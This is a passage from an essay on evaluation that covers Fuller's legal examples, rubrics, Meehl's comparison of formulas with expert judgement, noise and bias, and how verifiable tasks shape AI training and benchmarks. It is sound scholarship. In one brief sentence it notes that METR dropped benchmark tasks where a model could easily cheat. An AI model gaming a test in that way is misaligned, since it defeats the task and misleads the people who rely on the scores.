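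Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, thought Hart had conceded too little. In his example, some residents want to mount a working Second World War truck as a memorial on a pedestal in a park that bans vehicles. Schauer (2008) points out that the truck is plainly a vehicle in ordinary speech, so the example challenges Hart's view that the word's meaning settles whether the rule applies in core cases. Fuller held that nobody can tell whether the rule covers the truck without asking what the rule is for.

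Fuller's other example is a law against sleeping in railway stations. Police arrest a passenger who is sitting upright at 3 a.m., snoring gently while he waits for a delayed train. They also arrest a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. Only the passenger was asleep, but Fuller suggests that a judge could fine only the man with the blanket and still be faithful to the law.

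Ordinary checklists have the same weakness. A clerk checking a letter to tenants may tick "gives a phone number for questions" although the line closed last year. The letter meets the criterion as written but defeats its purpose. Fuller's argument is more troubling than Hart's for anyone who uses checklists, because it applies to items that seem easy. It also suggests a remedy, which is to explain the purpose of an item. If the checklist says that worried tenants must be able to reach someone, a sensible clerk will ring the number before ticking the box.

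Like the regress, these legal examples are about applying a criterion already written down. They support Sadler's premise that the meaning of criteria depends on the case, but they would apply equally to a complete list.

### Evidence from markers and peer reviewers

Bloxham, den Outer and colleagues, in *Let’s stop the pretence of consistent marking*, looked more systematically at the criteria that graders use. They studied 24 experienced UK assessors in four contrasting subjects with a form of the repertory grid, an interview method in which people compare items and explain in their own words how they differ. This can reveal criteria that people use but have not written down. The assessors varied in which criteria they chose, how they ranked them and how they scored students' work on them.

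This fits Sadler's observations that teachers work from different criteria and apply the same ones differently. But variation among graders doesn't show that no list could be complete. If one historian rewards originality and another careful use of sources, a rubric could include both. The variation might even be a reason to use a rubric, since a shared list can reduce disagreement even if it is incomplete. *What Is a Rubric?* cites a review by Jonsson and Svingby, who concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if they are analytic, specific to the topic, and accompanied by examples or training.

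Scientific peer reviewers have criteria but no rule for combining them. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) took ten major criteria from thirteen sets of guidelines, mostly for computer science conferences and journals. They sorted the criteria by how well a reviewer can establish the facts at the time of the decision.

| What reviewers can establish | Criteria |
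|---|---|
| Relatively reliable answers | Completeness of reporting |
| Limited answers | Technical correctness, methods, coverage of earlier literature, reproducibility, ethics |
| No reliable answers yet | Novelty, significance, fit with the venue, clarity |

Reviewers turn their views on these criteria into recommendations, and editors or conference chairs turn the recommendations into decisions. Neither step has a standard rule, so two papers could receive the same assessments on every criterion but different decisions. Wang and colleagues call this "criteria-to-decision indeterminacy".

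Peer reviewers can take anything into account, but their criteria don't determine a decision. A weighted sum has almost the opposite problem. A university's formula gives a definite grade, which may be wrong because the formula ignores something. A conference could adopt a formula to make its decisions more predictable, but Sadler's objections about thresholds and interactions would then apply.

Wang and colleagues support their position with guidelines and earlier research, but do not measure how often the same assessments lead to different decisions. Their classification is also debatable in places. They list clarity among the criteria without reliable answers because it depends on the reader's background, but a conference could ask several people from its intended audience to read a paper and explain the main result. Under their proposed reform, someone other than the reviewer would check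 whether a consequential judgement is clear and supported by enough evidence before it could influence the decision. This check does not require a complete list of criteria.

### Exceptions and fairness

Sadler observes that preset criteria almost never come with an escape clause, so students can treat them as binding. Adding one might seem to answer the whole argument. For example, the landlord could use the three scores for most letters but let graders depart from them if they give a written reason.

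3:16 AM develops this idea with an imaginary essay on *Macbeth*. The student ignores the usual discussion of character and history and writes brilliantly about time and space in the drama. The essay would lose marks under a rubric that requires historical context. The proposed alternative treats historical context as the normal evidence that a student understands the play, but allows an exceptional essay to show understanding in another way. A specialist panel would mark the essay twice and explain its decision in terms of what the exam is meant to assess.

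An escape clause keeps much of what people like about rubrics, including a written reason that others can challenge. But an exam board that adds one accepts Sadler's conclusion, because it would need the clause only if its criteria could give the wrong grade. The clause also works only if somebody notices the exceptional essay. A marker who scores each criterion in turn without considering the whole might never send it to the panel.

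The panel could also be wrong. Sadler lists well-documented faults in holistic grading. An average essay may get a lower grade because it follows excellent ones, graders may favour students they know to be diligent, and their standards may slide as they work through a large pile. Sadler nevertheless holds that a properly conducted holistic appraisal is truer than an analytic one because it is fuller. That doesn't follow unless the extra things a grader notices are relevant to quality. Knowing that a student is diligent, for example, gives the grader a fuller picture but makes the grade less accurate. Sadler does acknowledge that the problems with preset criteria are not enough to justify holistic grading.

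Students who followed the published criteria may also object to exceptions. If the rubric required historical context, one student may have spent a week on it while the student who wrote the unusual essay spent that week on something more interesting. Sadler proposes having students judge many examples themselves instead of publishing a list. This may work in a course that lasts for months, but it would be less help to someone sitting a national exam or a contractor bidding for work from a written specification.

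Fairness is a reason to grade by the promised criteria even if they turn out to be incomplete, but it isn't evidence that they were complete. Suppose the landlord promised a bonus to anyone whose draft scored at least 7 on all three criteria. Whoever wrote letter C has earned the bonus, because nobody mentioned empty flats. The landlord should pay it but should not pin up the letter.

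## When explicit rules do better than expert judgement

Sadler holds that a holistic appraisal is more accurate than an analytic one because it takes in more of the work. Psychologists have tested a similar claim about people for about a century. They have an expert predict how a student, a patient or a prisoner will turn out, use a formula to make a second prediction, and check both against the outcome. The formula is usually at least as accurate, which is the strongest evidence against relying on expert judgement.

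### Meehl's comparison

The American psychologist Paul Meehl set the terms for comparing expert judgement with formulas in his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) explains them. The question must have a short list of possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend if released. Both methods must use the same information, which the expert weighs mentally and the formula combines by a fixed procedure. The information can include an interviewer's impressions if somebody has recorded them in a form the formula can use. Meehl was therefore comparing ways of combining evidence, and holistic and analytic grading also differ mainly in how they combine it.

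The earliest study Meehl found was from the 1920s. The sociologist Ernest Burgess gave Illinois prisoners one point for each of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime after release, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess also compared the method with the predictions of two prison psychiatrists.

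| | Correct when predicting success on parole | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's points | 86% | 51% |

The points did at least as well as either psychiatrist on both measures, even though the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain" and the points gave a prediction for every man.

By 1954 Meehl had about 20 studies comparing formulas with experts. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that the formula equalled or beat the experts in every one. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, summarise a larger analysis that William Grove and colleagues published in 2000, covering 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology. Formulas did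 better in 63 studies and experts in eight, and there was no difference in 65. Formulas did much better at predicting college results, throat infections and suicide attempts, among other things. Where the two do equally well, there is still reason to use the formula if it costs less than the expert.

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) covers only hiring and university admissions. It combines 17 studies containing 25 separate samples. The table shows how strongly predictions correlated with later results, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

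| Later result | Formula | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts knew the jobs and organisations concerned, and often had more information than the formula used. They still did worse in 24 of the 25 samples. In the exception, which involved 38 students, faculty ratings had a correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.54 for the formula. Some of the formulas had an unfair advantage because researchers had fitted the weights to the same people whose results the formulas then predicted. The averages in the table are adjusted for this. Under the strictest adjustment that Kuncel and colleagues tried, the formula no longer did better than the experts on two of the five results, but the experts did not do better on any.

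A correlation of 0.44 accounts for about 19% of the variation in job performance, and one of 0.28 for about 8%, so both methods leave most of that variation unexplained. *A meta-analysis of the relationship between individual assessments and job performance* (2015) covers 39 studies in which assessors combined several kinds of information into an overall opinion of a candidate, and concludes that their recommendations were useful predictors. However, a simple formula usually predicts performance better from the same information.

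### Why equal weights do well

People who build formulas often choose the weights by fitting them to past cases. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, shows that this may be unnecessary. In one example, Dawes tried to predict how faculty at the University of Oregon would later rate psychology graduate students, using the students' entrance test scores, their undergraduate grades and how selective their previous college was.

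The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ratings, although Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students for this comparison. A formula with fitted weights had a correlation of 0.38 when tested on students not used to fit it, and a formula with equal weights had a correlation of 0.48.

Dawes uses two applicants to show why the exact weights matter so little. One has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and the other has 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers would make the grades almost irrelevant, because test scores are in the hundreds. Serious applicants range from 500 to 800 on the test and from 3.0 to 4.0 in grades, so a simple way to put both on a common scale is to record how far up each range an applicant falls.

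| | Test | Grades | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | 250/300 = 0.83 | 0.30 | 1.13 |
| Second applicant | 180/300 = 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.30 |

The second applicant scores higher with equal weights, and continues to do so until the test carries more than about 63% of the weight. Two professors who argue over whether the test should carry 40% or 60% would therefore admit the same person.

Formulas with different weights can still produce similar results. Suppose two qualities, X and Y, are unrelated and vary equally. The totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y reflect opposite views about which quality matters more, but their correlation is still 0.80. Fitted weights also pick up chance patterns in the cases used to fit them. Dawes estimates that researchers need 15 or 20 cases for every quality in the formula before fitted weights outperform equal ones.

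Dawes and Bernard Corrigan had also tried random weights. They generated 10,000 sets for each of several problems and fixed only the direction of each weight, so that, for instance, higher grades always counted in an applicant's favour.

| Prediction | Average judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
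| Grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Another experiment weakens Sadler's objection that sums ignore interactions. In 1961 Yntema and Torgerson asked people to estimate the value of ellipses. The experimenters calculated the true value by multiplying size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the products, so it depended entirely on interactions. People learnt the true value after each guess, and their estimates reached a correlation of 0.84 with it. An equally weighted sum of the three features had a correlation of 0.97.

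The sum did well because more of any feature always made an ellipse more valuable. It would do worse with a feature that sometimes helps and sometimes harms, such as a cheerful tone in a letter to tenants. Even with a high correlation, the sum can be seriously wrong about individual cases. Those mistakes matter more to someone choosing one letter than to someone admitting a hundred students.

### Bias and noise

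Experts do worse than explicit rules partly because they are inconsistent. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who used personality test scores to decide whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He worked out how much weight each clinician typically gave to each score, then used those weights to predict the diagnoses. For 26 of the 29, the formula based on the clinician's own judgements was more accurate than the clinician. The formula added no medical knowledge but applied the clinician's usual policy consistently, so most of the clinicians' departures from that policy must have been mistakes.

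Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this kind of inconsistency noise in their 2021 book of that name. Bias is the average error, such as marking every letter two points too high. Noise is unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be the same. Suppose a letter deserves 6 out of 10, and one group of four advisers gives it 4, 5, 7 and 8, while all four advisers in a second group give it 8. The first group is noisy but has no bias, and the second has a bias of 2 but no noise. The average squared error is 2.5 for the first group and 4 for the second, so the group that agrees perfectly is less accurate. In general, the average squared error is the square of the bias plus the square of the noise, if noise means the standard deviation of the judgements.

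Noise arises because some graders are harsher than others, some care more about particular faults, and the same grader may give a different mark on a different day. The differences can be much larger than managers expect. At one insurance company in the book, executives guessed that two underwriters pricing the same case would differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%.

Graders are also prone to the halo effect, in which one good quality raises the scores for others. In 1920 Edward Thorndike found that army officers' ratings of men's physique, intelligence and character rose and fell together more than seemed plausible. The effect occurs in analytic grading too. A neat layout may earn a letter extra points for tone, and adding up the scores consistently will not remove them.

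An order effect occurs when the work a grader has just read changes the next verdict, as when an average essay gets a lower mark because it follows excellent ones. If every grader reads the essays in the same order, the effect biases all their marks against the same essay. Giving each grader a different random order turns this bias into noise, which averaging several graders' marks will reduce.

The best-known evidence about fatigue is weaker. A 2011 study of Israeli parole hearings found that the share of favourable decisions fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then recovered after a break. Critics pointed out that the order of cases was not random and that prisoners without lawyers tended to come last. The study therefore does not show how much worse graders get when they are tired, though they may well get worse.

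An organisation can measure noise from the verdicts alone, as it can reliability, but it needs an external outcome to measure bias. A computer that always applies the same rule to the same scores adds no noise of its own, but the rule may still be biased.

### Why the contest favours formulas

Recht argues that formulas beat expert judgement almost by definition once the organisers have fixed the possible outcomes and agreed to judge predictions by their average score. Suppose 100 applicants look identical in the recorded data, and 70 of them go on to finish a course. A common penalty is (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability of finishing and y is 1 if the applicant finishes and 0 if not. Predicting 0.7 for everyone gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Any other single prediction gives a higher average penalty, such as 0.30 for predicting that everyone will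 certainly finish.

An expert who has only the same data cannot tell these applicants apart, so giving them different predictions is guessing. The best available prediction is the past success rate of similar people, as long as the future resembles the past. This explains why formulas should predict better than experts who have the same information, but not why experts who knew more than the formula still did worse in many of the samples that Kuncel and colleagues collected. Those experts could have used the extra information well, but the studies show that they generally didn't.

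The comparison between rules and experts also leaves out evaluations with no outcome to predict, which in Sadler's view include most grading. The outcomes the psychologists used themselves depend on holistic judgement, since Kuncel and colleagues measured job performance by supervisors' ratings and Dawes used ratings by the faculty.

The Oregon faculty's opinions were better informed than the admissions committee's, however. They rated only students they felt comfortable rating, and Dawes averaged the opinions of between five and six people per student. The study therefore shows that a formula applied to an application form can predict the faculty's considered opinion better than an admissions committee can, but it gives no reason to think that the formula could replace that opinion.

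### The broken leg

Meehl gave a famous example of when an expert should overrule a formula. A table of past behaviour shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this should lower the probability to nearly zero, even if the table doesn't account for broken legs.

Letter C, which reveals to burglars which flats will be empty, is similar because one fact outside the scoring system settles the matter. Such cases justify letting people override a rule, but not whenever a case feels unusual, because many do. Meehl proposed recording how often experts are right when they insist that a case is different, and ignoring them if the table does better.

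Evidence so far suggests that experts override formulas too often. Kuncel and colleagues explain that judges often give the same fact more weight for one candidate than for another, and that these adjustments usually make predictions worse. They cite a review by Karelaia and Hogarth, which found that judges typically added little or nothing to the predictions of a simple weighted formula.

An adviser who is excellent at spotting broken legs can still do harm by overriding a rule too often. Suppose a rule for approving letters is right 70% of the time, and an adviser reverses 100 of its verdicts. Ten involve a real broken leg, and the rule was wrong in all of them. In the other 90, the adviser has only a feeling, and the rule was right in 70% of them, so reversing them corrects 27 mistakes and introduces 63. In total, the adviser corrects 37 mistakes and introduces 63. If the adviser had reversed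 only 20 verdicts, including the same ten broken legs, the reversals would have corrected 13 mistakes and introduced seven.

One practical policy is to require a specific fact, such as "the letter lists the empty flats", before anyone overrides the rule. A bad feeling would not be enough. This would sometimes exclude the tacit knowledge that Polanyi described, so it matters whose intuitions have been accurate in the past.

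### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman made a career of finding flaws in intuition, while Gary Klein studied how firefighters and nurses use it successfully. When they worked together, they expected to disagree but mostly didn't. They conclude that intuition deserves trust under two conditions:

- The environment is regular enough that reliable signs of what will happen exist, even if nobody can name them.
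- The person has had enough practice to learn those signs, with rapid and clear feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care met both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a serious infection before blood tests showed it, although at first they could not explain how. Long-term political forecasters fail the first condition. Philip Tetlock followed forecasts for years and found that highly educated experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. A firefighter with long experience of other fires may still fail the second condition when facing a type of building that nobody has seen burn.

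People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback when their own actions influence the outcome they predicted. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that patients were about to develop typhoid and checked by feeling their tongues. He did not wash his hands between patients, so he was spreading the disease he predicted. Dawes gives the milder example of a waiter who expects certain customers to tip badly, serves them less attentively, and gets bad tips.

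Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone meets the conditions. As a young officer, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure that he understood each one. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were nearly worthless, but he continued to feel sure. Skill in one task also may not carry over to another, so an auditor may be good at checking unpaid bills but poor at detecting fraud.

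These conditions help explain the results in hiring and admissions. Kahneman and Klein cite a review in which James Shanteau listed admissions officers and personnel selectors among the professions that showed poor expertise, and livestock judges and chess masters among those that showed good expertise. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise exists but emerges only under specifiable conditions. Studies of recruiters therefore don't show that nurses should ignore their suspicions.

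Many graders, like the recruiters, get little feedback on their judgements. A university teacher may mark thousands of essays without finding out whether any grade was right. Discussions with colleagues bring the teacher's marks closer to theirs, which helps only to the extent that theirs are accurate. A housing adviser can learn more easily when tenants ring to complain the day after a letter arrives. An adviser who never hears from tenants might gain confidence but little skill from twenty years of approving letters.

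### People notice and a rule combines

Experts may be good at noticing relevant features even when they combine them badly. Dawes cites a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn of doctors who examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then often fatal. The doctors scored features of each sample and rated the overall severity of the disease. Their severity ratings had almost no relationship with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined their feature scores predicted survival time.

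The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, because Dawes describes their overall rating as a measure of severity rather than a forecast of survival. Even so, the features they recorded contained information about survival that their overall rating lacked. The computer relied on the doctors' scores for its input.

This suggests that experts should decide what to look for and score it, and a rule should combine the scores. Dawes thinks the skill lies in choosing the right features, and that adding up their scores is then enough. In the tenant letter example, the housing adviser would still read each draft and score its tone, but would not decide how much a cold tone counts relative to a complete list of dates. Weights agreed beforehand would settle that, except when a rare, decisive fact they didn't cover should override them.

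Dawes also recommends this method when no outcome is available. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to change to a new bullet, and civil liberties groups opposed the change. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and arrived at three dimensions: stopping an attacker from firing back, limiting serious injury and limiting the danger to bystanders. Ballistics experts rated the bullets on each. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the dimensions equally. They found a bullet that was better than the existing one at stopping attackers and less likely to injure people, and the city adopted it.

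Here the result did not depend heavily on the weights, because the new bullet beat the old one on effectiveness and safety. When each option is better at something, as with letters A and B, a rule makes the trade-off consistent but gives no evidence that it is right. The division of labour also does not correct for a missing criterion. If nobody had thought of bystanders, the experts would not have rated the danger to them.

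### Which AI outputs have an outcome

Some AI outputs can be tested against later facts, such as whether code fails in use, a forecast comes true, or a repair fixes the boiler. For work like this, evaluators could repeat Meehl's comparison of explicit rules with expert judgement instead of arguing about which does better.

Suppose a software company asks reviewers to score every AI-written change for simplicity, test coverage and error handling, and to give an overall verdict. Six months later, the company checks which changes caused failures. If the sum of the scores predicted failures better than the overall verdicts, the company should combine the scores by rule. If the verdicts predicted better, the reviewers were probably noticing something that the three scores didn't measure.

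The company would not know whether the changes it rejected would have failed, because they never went into use. It could test some of them on a copy of the system. It would also need to decide whether failure is all it cares about. Software maintainers may reject working code for other reasons, and the company could not tell from a count of failures whether they were right.

Advice is harder to test. A person with back pain who follows a model's suggestions may recover, but might have recovered anyway. Researchers would have to randomly assign many similar people to receive different advice and compare the results. Such a trial could test both the model and the rubric used to score it. HealthBench's rubrics record what physicians want in a reply, and a trial could show whether higher-scoring replies leave patients in better health.

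Any formula fitted to these outcomes might soon become inaccurate. Kahneman and Klein list stable conditions among the requirements for using a formula, and Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems because old ones lose accuracy. If last year's model often left out error handling and this year's always includes it, the score for error handling will no longer help predict which changes fail. The company would have to keep collecting outcomes as models changed.

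For other outputs, the later facts are almost useless for judging quality. If a model drafts a letter of condolence, the family might write back to thank the sender, but they would probably do that whatever they thought of the letter.

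## How task difficulty relates to the way work is evaluated

The difficulty of a task does not alone determine how it can be evaluated, although people often assume that a checklist is enough for simple work and that difficult work needs an expert's judgement. A letter of condolence takes ten minutes to write, but neither a checklist nor any later fact will show whether it was good. A mathematical proof can take years to find, and a computer can then check every step. "Difficult" can mean at least three things here, and each affects evaluation differently.

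### Doing, checking and saying what success is

A task is difficult to do if it takes a long time or unusual skill. Its result is difficult to check if competent people struggle to judge it. It may also be difficult to say what would count as success, even with a finished attempt to look at. A task can have any combination of these difficulties.

| | Easy to do | Hard to do |
|---|---|---|
| Success is easy to state and easy to check | Put twenty names in alphabetical order | Find a formal proof of an open conjecture |
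| Success is easy to state but hard to check | Propose a diet that helps people live longer | Design a drug that prevents dementia |
| Success is hard to state but easy to check | Draw something people recognise as a bus | Write a joke that makes a room laugh |
| Success is hard to state and hard to check | Write a condolence note | Choose a direction for a research team |

The tasks on the right are harder than those on the left, but evaluators can assess both tasks in a row in much the same way. Measurement suits the tasks in the top row, which include some of the hardest problems anyone has solved, but evaluators need contextual judgement for those in the bottom row, even for a four-sentence note.

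The third row is easy to overlook. Nobody can write down in advance what will make a joke funny, but a comedian knows within seconds whether the room laughed. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about images: people can reliably tell whether one contains a bus, even though they would struggle to specify what makes the answer correct.

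Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives examples comparing the effort of doing a task with the effort of checking it. A sudoku takes many attempts to solve but only a moment to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet proposed in one sentence could take years to test.

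People can also make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand. A competition maths problem is trivial to mark with an answer key, and a program is much easier to check if somebody has already written thorough tests. Rubrics like those in APEX-Agents similarly make professional work easier to check.

This preparation includes deciding what success means, which can be hard even in software. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how METR, a non-profit evaluator, changed a set of 170 tasks it uses to test AI models. METR removed 15 tasks and redefined 40 others, generally because a description was confusing, a model could easily cheat or the scoring contained errors.

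### Why results are hard to check

Several unrelated problems can make a result hard to check:

- The check may be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers a set of 50 tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Timing two specialists on every task would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.
- The answer may take years to arrive, as with the diet.
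- Few people may be qualified to judge the work.
- Attempts may be too poor to grade. For *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, the author gave 12 models from a three-year period the same task, which was to reproduce a piece of research. The earliest models got nowhere near a right answer. No check could have given them any credit, and people might have concluded that the task was impossible to check.
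- People may not know what they want, or may want different things.
- The only decisive test may be too dangerous to run.

The only clear reason to prefer contextual judgement is uncertainty or disagreement about the goal. An expensive or slow check can still use criteria fixed in advance. AI developers can pay for expensive checks, so models may learn tasks that need such checks long before they learn tasks whose goal nobody can state.

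### Ill-structured and wicked problems

In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Herbert Simon (1973) defined a well-structured problem partly by its having a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, one that a machine could apply. An architect starting to design a house has no such criterion. Simon thought that architects cope by working on smaller problems, one at a time, and recalling requirements as each part of the design brings them to mind. For example, an architect may think about where coats will hang only after placing the front door. The criterion emerges during the design, but it may be perfectly clear by the time the architect uses it.

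Simon saw a risk in this method, because a later decision may undo an earlier one whose reasons the architect has forgotten. Sadler had a similar worry about long rubrics, that a grader who divides an essay into parts may lose what connected them. Simon also thought the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems was vague and depended partly on the solver's abilities. The rules of chess, for example, are exact, but no player can work through every continuation to test whether an opening move is the best one.

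Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, called the problems of social policy "wicked", in contrast to "tame" problems such as solving an equation. Someone who thinks that poverty comes from a lack of jobs will expect different things of an anti-poverty programme than someone who blames bad schools. Planners cannot tell when they have solved such a problem, so they stop when they run out of time, money or patience. They also have no final test, because a policy's consequences continue for decades. Nor can they build a motorway to see how it works and then undo its effects.

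Simon's architect can make progress by dividing up the problem, but that doesn't settle a disagreement about values. Neither does an expert's judgement, which is why Guba and Lincoln had their evaluators negotiate with the groups affected. Rittel and Webber wrote about large public problems, but small ones can share some of the same features. For example, thirty tenants may argue for months over what colour to paint a shared hallway, even though a decorator could do the painting in a day.

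In *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Shbita (2026) examined IFEval, which applies fixed checks to an ill-defined task. It tests whether models follow instructions by checking properties such as length and the use of keywords. A program that always answered "AAA" scored 17.55, and GPT-2, an early language model, scored 19.72. The checks were clearly measuring something other than whether an answer was useful, although both scores are low and a test that gives useless answers a few points can still distinguish good models from bad ones.

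Zhou and Shbita would divide the checking between programs and model judges much as Yu and colleagues do, but they also recommend reporting a separate score for each criterion. When they asked models to turn written descriptions into diagrams, adding examples to the instructions raised one small model's logic score from 67.71 to 80.58, while its combined score fell. A developer who saw only the combined score would have concluded that the examples were useless.

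### Wei's claim about what AI learns

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers cannot train a model this way on a task that has no checker. Wei therefore proposes a "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A formal proof meets Wei's five conditions for verifiability far better than a letter asking tenants to move out.

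| Condition | Formal proof | Tenant letter |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes, once they agree on the theorem | Only about matters such as dates |
| Checking takes seconds | Often | Yes for dates, but not for a person judging tone |
| Many solutions can be checked at once | Yes | Only with a program or model judge |
| The verdict closely follows quality | Yes, if quality means correctness | Doubtful for tone |
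| Solutions can be ranked | No, a proof passes or fails | Yes, by comparing drafts |

Wei calls the fourth condition "low noise", but it also requires validity. A checker that always rewards cheerful letters has no noise in Kahneman's sense, yet training a model with it would produce cheerful letters to people who have to leave their homes for six weeks. The fifth condition matters less than the others because developers can average a pass-or-fail score over many problems.

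Wei's main example is Google's AlphaEvolve, which repeatedly proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length one. Anyone can check whether a proposed arrangement fits and measure the outer hexagon, so the system can try enormous numbers of arrangements without asking a person to evaluate them.

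The word "proportional" suggests more precision than the evidence allows, since Wei measures neither verifiability nor ease of training. Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that models have solved them so far. But Wei also observes that hard-to-check benchmarks rarely become popular, so the record shows that AI can learn many checkable tasks and provides much less evidence about the others. The law also predicts that AI will solve every checkable task that is possible to solve. This is hard to refute because a defender can always say that an unsolved task is impossible or needs more time.

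Writing is an awkward case for a simple version of the law, because models write well although nobody has a complete list of criteria for good writing. Bowkis and colleagues explain this by pointing out that people can usually recognise good writing, so their feedback is a reliable training signal. If so, training needs many reliable verdicts, which can come from contextual judgement as well as from preset criteria. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy makes a similar claim to Wei's, but adds that models may learn less verifiable skills through imitation or by generalising from other training.

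### Proofs, office work and research proposals

Three results from the second half of 2026 seem to fit Wei's claim.

| Work | How people evaluated it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs of open problems in mathematics | The program Lean checked many of them | A large number of successes |
| Tasks from a research organisation's daily work | Staff graded them by hand | No model met the standard for an employee |
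| Choosing the better of two research proposals | Comparison with researchers' preferences | The best model was right 60% of the time, against about 77% for people |

Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog, about 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October came with Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of them came with Lean code. Lean checks whether a proof is valid, but someone still has to confirm that it proves the right theorem.

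The office work comes from Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a set of tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. Models have to gather context and use tools, and staff grade the results by the standards they apply to each other's work. In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

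In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six newer models, and still none met the standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, likewise says Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

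Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models could predict which proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. They built the test in several steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing safety tests do not cover.
2. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers worked on each question.
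3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs, revised their scores and recorded how confident they were.
4. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs, which left 92.

Before discussion, researchers agreed with each other's preferences only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only strongly confident preferences recorded after discussion. The 77% applies to the final 92 pairs, so it describes agreement on relatively clear cases. A stricter comparison, using only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gave 83% but covered only 50 pairs.

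Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, and every other model scored close enough to 50% that its result could have been due to chance. The lowest score was about 41%. A score below chance may be bad luck in such a small test, or may mean the model's preferences are consistently opposite to researchers'.

Some evidence suggests that the models make a consistent mistake. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have been right on only about a quarter of the other 18, whose proposals answered the same question. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did so anyway. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs, or about three pairs. Part of what looks like poor taste in research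 may therefore be a habit of rewarding direct answers.

### Difficulty, training or the mode of evaluation

Task difficulty doesn't explain these results well. AI solved some problems that mathematicians had failed for years to solve. The TASTE researchers had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals, or about six minutes each. Models did better on the work that takes people far longer, although judging a proposal in six minutes also depends on years of experience.

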